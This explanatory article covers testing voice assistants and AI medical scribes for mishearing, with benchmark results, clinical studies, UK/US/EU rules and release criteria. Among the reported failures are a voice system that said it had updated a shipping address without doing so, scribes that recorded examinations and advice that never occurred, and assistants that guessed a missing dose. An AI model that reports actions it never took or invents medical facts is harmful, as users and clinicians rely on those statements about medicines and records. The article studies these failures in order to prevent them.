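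Confirming every critical value with every user avoids that problem. Everyone gets the first question, but people whose speech the recognizer handles poorly still get most of the follow-up questions. A developer can limit these by having the assistant switch methods after a failed attempt. If the recognizer has twice failed to get a drug's name, the assistant could show a short list to tap or let the user type the first few letters. If a caller has no screen, it could transfer the call to a person.

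## Testing the complete assistant and checking it in use

An assistant may get the drug and dose right, ask "Fifteen milligrams of hydroxyzine, is that right?", and then fail to respond when the user answers "Yes". This failure to respond to one-word replies is common in some recent systems, and separate tests of the recognizer and the language model wouldn't reveal it. Developers therefore also have to test whole conversations.

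### Testing a question with the dose removed

*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-step test called TRACE. In the paper's example, someone asks an assistant to send a package to "fifteen Oak Street". The same steps work for a medical question such as "Can I take fifteen milligrams of hydroxyzine with my other tablets?"

1. **Task.** The developer defines success and lists forbidden actions. Here, the assistant succeeds if it checks 15 mg of hydroxyzine against the user's medication list and gives the right advice within a set number of turns. It must not give advice about another drug or dose, or guess a dose that the user hasn't supplied.
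2. **Recording.** People record the question, and the developer marks where "fifteen" starts and ends.
3. **Acoustics.** The developer keeps the original and makes a copy in which silence replaces "fifteen", as if the phone line had cut out. Nothing else, such as the user's record, may reveal the dose.
4. **Comparison.** The same assistant receives each version in a fresh conversation with identical settings. If it asks for the dose, a simulated user replies according to a fixed rule.
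5. **Effects.** The developer compares success, forbidden actions (violations), recovery and the user's extra effort.

The table shows how the scoring works, using invented outcomes. The counts are the hypothetical ones that Ivry and colleagues use for the package, applied here to the dose question.

| Recording | What happens | Success | Violation | Extra user turns | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
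| Original | Gives the right advice about 15 mg | Yes | No | 0 | 9 |
| Original | Gives advice about 50 mg, then corrects it when the user objects | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Dose removed | Asks for the dose and gives the right advice | Yes | No | 1 | 6 |
| Dose removed | Asks for the dose, but the user gives up | No | No | 1 | 2 |
| Dose removed | Guesses 15 mg | No | Yes | 0 | 2 |

Removing the dose lowered success from 90% to 60% and raised violations from 10% to 20%. The average number of extra turns rose from 0.1 to 0.8. The assistant tried to recover the missing dose in eight conversations and recovered it in six, a recovery rate of 75%.

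A lucky guess counts as a violation because the next one may be wrong. Advice about the wrong dose also counts, even if the assistant corrects it later. This rule matters more for advice than for package orders because the assistant can cancel an order but can't take back its advice once the user has hung up.

Ten recordings are too few for a reliable result. If three recordings went from success to failure and none went the other way, a standard paired test would give a p-value of 0.25. Six such changes would give 0.03. If 30% of recordings got worse, the developer would need about 20 recordings, preferably from 20 different people, to expect six changes.

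Silence also makes the problem fairly obvious, so a second copy could instead add noise that leaves "fifteen" just audible, to test whether the assistant mistakes it for "fifty". In a third, a bystander could say "fifty" in the background. In a fourth, the user could say "fifty, sorry, fifteen", to test whether the assistant acts before the correction.

Ivry and colleagues have not yet tried TRACE on real voice agents. In their example, the user's replies have no added noise, but a user who asks a question in a noisy kitchen will also reply from there. A developer should add noise to the replies too, or the measured recovery rate will probably be too high.

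### What tests of whole conversations have found

Three recent tests used customer service calls. Such calls are easier to score than advice, because a program can check whether the right record changed. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company.

| System | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
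| GPT-5, typed conversation | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, typed conversation | 54% |
| Three voice systems, clean sound | 31% to 51% |
| Three voice systems, realistic conditions | 26% to 38% |

The realistic conditions combined noise, accents, gaps in the audio and interruptions. When the researchers added these separately to the shop tasks, accents lowered the completion rate by 10 percentage points on average, interruptions and similar behaviour by 7, and noise by 4. Accents lowered the rate by 18 points for xAI's system but only 1 point for Google's. The accents came from synthetic voices, so these figures are a rough guide.

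The comparison with GPT-5 exaggerates the harm done by speech, because GPT-5 could reason at length before it replied and the voice systems couldn't. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason in this way, scored only 3 points higher in typed conversation than the best voice system did with clean audio.

Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed conversations and blamed the voice system for 77 of them. Of those 77, 26 (about a third) began with a transcription error and 29 with an error of logic. In another 12, the system made something up, as when one said "I've updated your shipping address" without changing anything. Transcription errors may start a smaller share of failures in general, because the researchers chose tasks that text models could already do.

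A single early mishearing often caused the whole call to fail. The systems got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them, so they couldn't confirm who was calling or do anything else. A pharmacy assistant that has to find a patient's record before it can help would have the same weakness.

*EVA-Bench* measured how often 12 systems successfully checked a caller's identity. The second column of results is an average of the published figures for each system, counting only calls the system didn't abandon.

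| Design | Identity confirmed, all calls | Identity confirmed, finished calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cascade (7 systems) | 77% | 84% |
| Audio-language model with a separate voice (2) | 88% | 90% |
| Single model for listening and speaking (3) | 88% | 89% |

Across all calls, the cascades were 11 percentage points behind the single models. Among finished calls, the gap was about 4 points. Much of the overall gap therefore came from systems that stopped responding. In five of the seven cascades, more than half of these failures followed a reply of fewer than five words, often something like "Yes, that's correct". Adding a read-back to one of these systems could make it fail more often, because each read-back prompts a short reply.

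Mishearing still mattered. Among the seven cascades, those whose recognizers got more names, codes and other key details right tended to complete more tasks (a correlation of 0.93). But accurate transcription alone wasn't enough, since two systems with the same recognizer and different language models completed 61% and 47% of tasks.

The assistant can also say a value wrongly after recognizing it correctly. GPT-Realtime-1.5 read out a ten-digit number with one digit missing, and another system said "LEX" for the airport code LAX. A tester who reads only the text of a reply could miss a wrong dose in the audio.

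As in τ-Elicitation, one successful call was weak evidence of reliability in *EVA-Bench*, which ran each scenario five times. For the median system, the share of scenarios it got right at least once was 44 percentage points higher than its estimated chance of getting a scenario right all five times.

### A television in the room

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice systems on calls to an electricity company. A simulated caller made two to four requests in each of 100 tasks, and each system tried every task three times.

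| Background | Calls completed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

The television wasn't especially loud, because the researchers set the energy of all the background sounds at 0.3% of a reference level for speech. But the systems treated the broadcast as the caller's speech and either answered it or cancelled their own replies. Nine of the 14 systems completed fewer than 5% of calls with the television on.

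This failure is mostly different from mishearing, because a recognizer that transcribed every word of the broadcast correctly would still pass those words to the language model as if the user had said them. If the television were showing an advertisement for a blood thinner, an assistant might add the drug to the user's question. Software that isolates one person's voice could help, and a developer can use TRACE to compare the assistant with and without it.

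The result depends partly on settings. Meyer and colleagues ran OpenAI's Realtime models without noise reduction and turned it off in another product. They also deliberately chose difficult tasks, so 38.7% is a poor guide to how often a system can answer one simple question. The drop with the television on is more informative, though the mix of tasks varied somewhat between background conditions.

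Of the 2,072 calls in which the simulated caller rated its goals as met, 1,122 (54.2%) had failed. For example, a caller who is told "your payment is recorded" might have no way of knowing that the amount was wrong. A real user who receives fluent advice about hydralazine has the same problem, so high satisfaction scores are weak evidence that an assistant is safe.

Developers can find out which of their assistant's failures come from speech by repeating each failed conversation with the user's exact words typed in. The spoken and typed versions should each be run several times. If the assistant still fails with typed words, mishearing isn't the only cause. If it succeeds, someone should listen to the recording, because the cause could be a misheard word, another voice or bad timing.

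### How much a human reviewer catches

A person who checks the text can remove most recognition errors. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 medical notes that 144 American doctors dictated in 2016. A speech recognizer produced the first version, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, including through billing or legal problems.

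| Version | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizer | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The number of clinically significant errors fell by 91% after the transcriptionist's work, and the number remaining fell by about half after the doctor's. Some dangerous errors remained after both steps. One doctor prescribed oxycodone, a strong opioid, every four hours "as needed" for pain. The recognizer left out "as needed", and the words were still missing from the signed note.

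Some doctors apparently signed notes without reading them carefully. Transcriptionists leave a visible blank, such as a row of question marks, where they can't make out a word, and 16 signed notes contained one. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant. A plausible wrong drug name is much harder to notice than a blank.

Little of this protection applies to advice that no professional checks. The most effective reviewer, a trained person with access to the recording, is missing. Like the doctor, the user knows what they said, but they usually lack the doctor's medical knowledge, and the reply they hear may not repeat the wrong word. Review by a transcriptionist would also be far too slow for a spoken conversation, since half of the notes took more than an hour to come back.

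The recognizer's row therefore best represents an ordinary voice assistant, although the software is ten years old and its error rates are out of date. A professional could still listen to a sample of conversations afterwards. This would usually be too late to help those users, but it could reveal a fault before it affects many more people.

### Mishearing and bad summaries in AI medical notes

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical note, also replace the transcriptionist, so the clinician is the only professional who checks the note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations and examined the 565 notes. One AI model searched for possible errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes.

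Two clinicians checked separate samples of the surviving errors. One upheld 20 of 21, and the other upheld all 12. They were also shown some errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, and they accepted all of them, so either the AI reviewers were too strict or the clinicians agreed too easily.

The measured error rate depends heavily on the standard of review. When Fox and colleagues gave the same reviewing model a more lenient instruction, the share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes were judged to contain an error, depending on the standard. A hospital that compares two products should therefore have the same reviewers apply the same rules to both.

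Fox and colleagues don't separate recognition errors from summarizing errors, but comparing the products helps distinguish them. Scribe A received written transcripts, so it couldn't make recognition errors, yet 21.3% of its notes contained an error. The figures for Scribes B and C, which received audio, were 40.4% and 42.3%.

The products differ in other ways too, so the gap of about 20 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of mishearing alone. Many of the audio products' errors had nothing to do with sound. Both recorded physical examinations that couldn't have happened in a telephone consultation. They also recorded planned tests as already done and changed "yesterday" to a calendar date.

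Other errors are more likely to come from mishearing. Scribe C changed Cetraben, a cream for dry skin, to cetirizine, an antihistamine with a similar name. Scribe B recorded a blood sugar result of about 7.7% as 7.0%. A wrong number doesn't prove mishearing, though, since six of the 21 errors in diabetes results came from Scribe A. When a doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, Scribe B's note gave the dose as 500 mg. The tablet strength was right, so the scribe more likely lost the "two" while summarizing.

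In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible. Scribe B wrote that the patient was allergic to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold it during a suspected heart attack. A better recognizer might not have helped, because the audio didn't contain the answer. The scribe should have left the field blank or marked it as unclear.

### What patients and doctors report

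In *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), Healthwatch England, the country's official patient watchdog, reports on 44 patients' stories and a poll of 4,039 adults. Several patients had found errors that a health professional missed. One, who worked in healthcare, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Patients worried that people with speech difficulties, regional accents or a different first language would be affected most.

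The stories came from people who chose to send them, so they can't show how common errors are. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more errors than clinicians who write their own notes. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if professionals clearly committed to checking the output. Patients who don't know a scribe is in use have little reason to look for its mistakes, and nearly 90% of respondents with a recent appointment weren't aware of one, although in many cases there may not have been one.

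The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes more of the watchdog's cases. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name, which may well have been a speech recognition error. Another dropped "null" from "null demyelination", so the patient was told of nerve damage that the test hadn't found. Either the recognizer or the summarizing model could have dropped the word. A third recorded advice to continue Prozac, an antidepressant that the doctor had never mentioned. The Next Web attributes the cases to small errors in real sentences, but that doesn't explain why the record included advice about a drug the doctor hadn't mentioned.

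Doctors also report errors, though many like the tools. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 British family doctors in August 2025. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 32% reported errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. But 55% rated the notes as better than their usual ones. These figures are based on the doctors' own impressions, so they leave out any errors the doctors didn't notice.

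The South West Clinical Senate (2026), which advises the NHS in that region, lists similar complaints about AI systems that patients use directly, including medication requests that the systems misunderstood or changed incorrectly. Patients wanted the NHS to track and review such errors.

### Rules in the UK, the US and the EU

In the UK, the rules depend largely on what the product does. According to The Next Web, under guidance from the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator, software that only transcribes speech is not a medical device, but software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment may be. An assistant that tells someone whether they can take hydroxyzine with their other tablets seems much closer to the second kind.

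The Next Web also reports that 27 scribes were in use in England without national oversight. NHS England publishes a list of suppliers, but according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026), the first 19 certified themselves as meeting its core requirements. A place on the list is therefore not evidence of independent testing.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports medical decisions from regulation as a device only if it is meant for health professionals who can check the basis of its recommendations. An assistant that advises patients directly doesn't qualify, although the Food and Drug Administration can choose not to enforce its device rules for low-risk products.

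Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, whether a product counts as a medical device also depends on its maker's intended purpose. Rule 11 of the regulation puts most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by an outside body. A developer who calls the product a general assistant may avoid these rules, but people will still ask it about their medicines.

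Financial rules can miss small recognition errors too. The US market access rule requires brokers to block orders above limits they set for price or size. Such a limit could stop an order for 50,000 shares but not an order for 50 shares from a customer who said 15. None of these laws sets a maximum error rate for drug names, doses or sums of money, so developers have to choose their own maximum rates and be able to defend them.

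### What to log and how to review it

After release, a developer can investigate a wrong answer only if the assistant has kept the evidence.

| What to save | What it can show |
| --- | --- |
| The user's audio and the transcript | Whether the recognizer changed a word |
| Tool calls and their results | Which drug, dose or sum the assistant used |
| The audio of the reply | Whether the assistant said the value correctly |
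| Confirmation questions and the user's answers | Whether the user had a chance to correct the error |
| The version and settings of each component | Whether an update caused the problem |

Version numbers are easy to overlook. Fox and colleagues couldn't get version numbers for any of the three scribes, so they could only give the dates of their tests. The order of events in the logs also matters. When Meyer and colleagues checked their scoring, they found that it had wrongly marked some calls as failures because results were missing from the logs or out of order.

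Recordings of people discussing their medicines are sensitive, and EU and UK data protection law gives health information special protection. The developer should tell users what the assistant keeps, limit who can listen to recordings, and delete them when they are no longer needed.

Reviewers should listen to a random sample of conversations as well as those that led to complaints, because users complain, correct the assistant or repeat a question only when they notice something wrong. The sample also has to include enough people from each main accent and language group.

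Even a good sample can take time to reveal a change. Suppose reviewers check 500 dose questions a week and normally find five wrong doses. An alarm set to go off at ten or more would give a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. If an update doubled the error rate, the alarm would go off in about 54%, so the developer would probably notice within two weeks. An assistant that answers 10,000 dose questions a day would give 1,400 extra wrong doses in that time. Developers should therefore repeat the full test before every update to the recognizer, the language model or the sound settings.

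### What should stop a release

For an assistant that answers questions about medicines, any of these findings seems serious enough to delay a release:

- It gives advice about a drug or dose that the user didn't say, without first confirming it.
- It guesses when the recording lacks the drug, the dose or a "not", even if the guess is right.
- It acts on words from a television or a bystander.
- It makes many more serious errors for one group of users, or the test included too few of them to tell.
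- Its logs don't show which drug and dose it used.

It is better to fix the size of the test and the highest acceptable rate of serious errors in advance than to block a release after a single failure of the first kind. Under a single-failure rule, a developer could pass by testing less, because a short test can easily miss a rare error. Every serious error should still lead to an investigation, a repair and a new test with recordings that the developer didn't use to make the repair.

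The developer doesn't always have to hold back the whole product. An assistant that fails tests of its dose advice could still give a pharmacy's opening hours and pass questions about medicines to a pharmacist. Keeping dose advice separate also lets the developer turn it off after release, as soon as reviewers find a serious fault, and leave the rest running.
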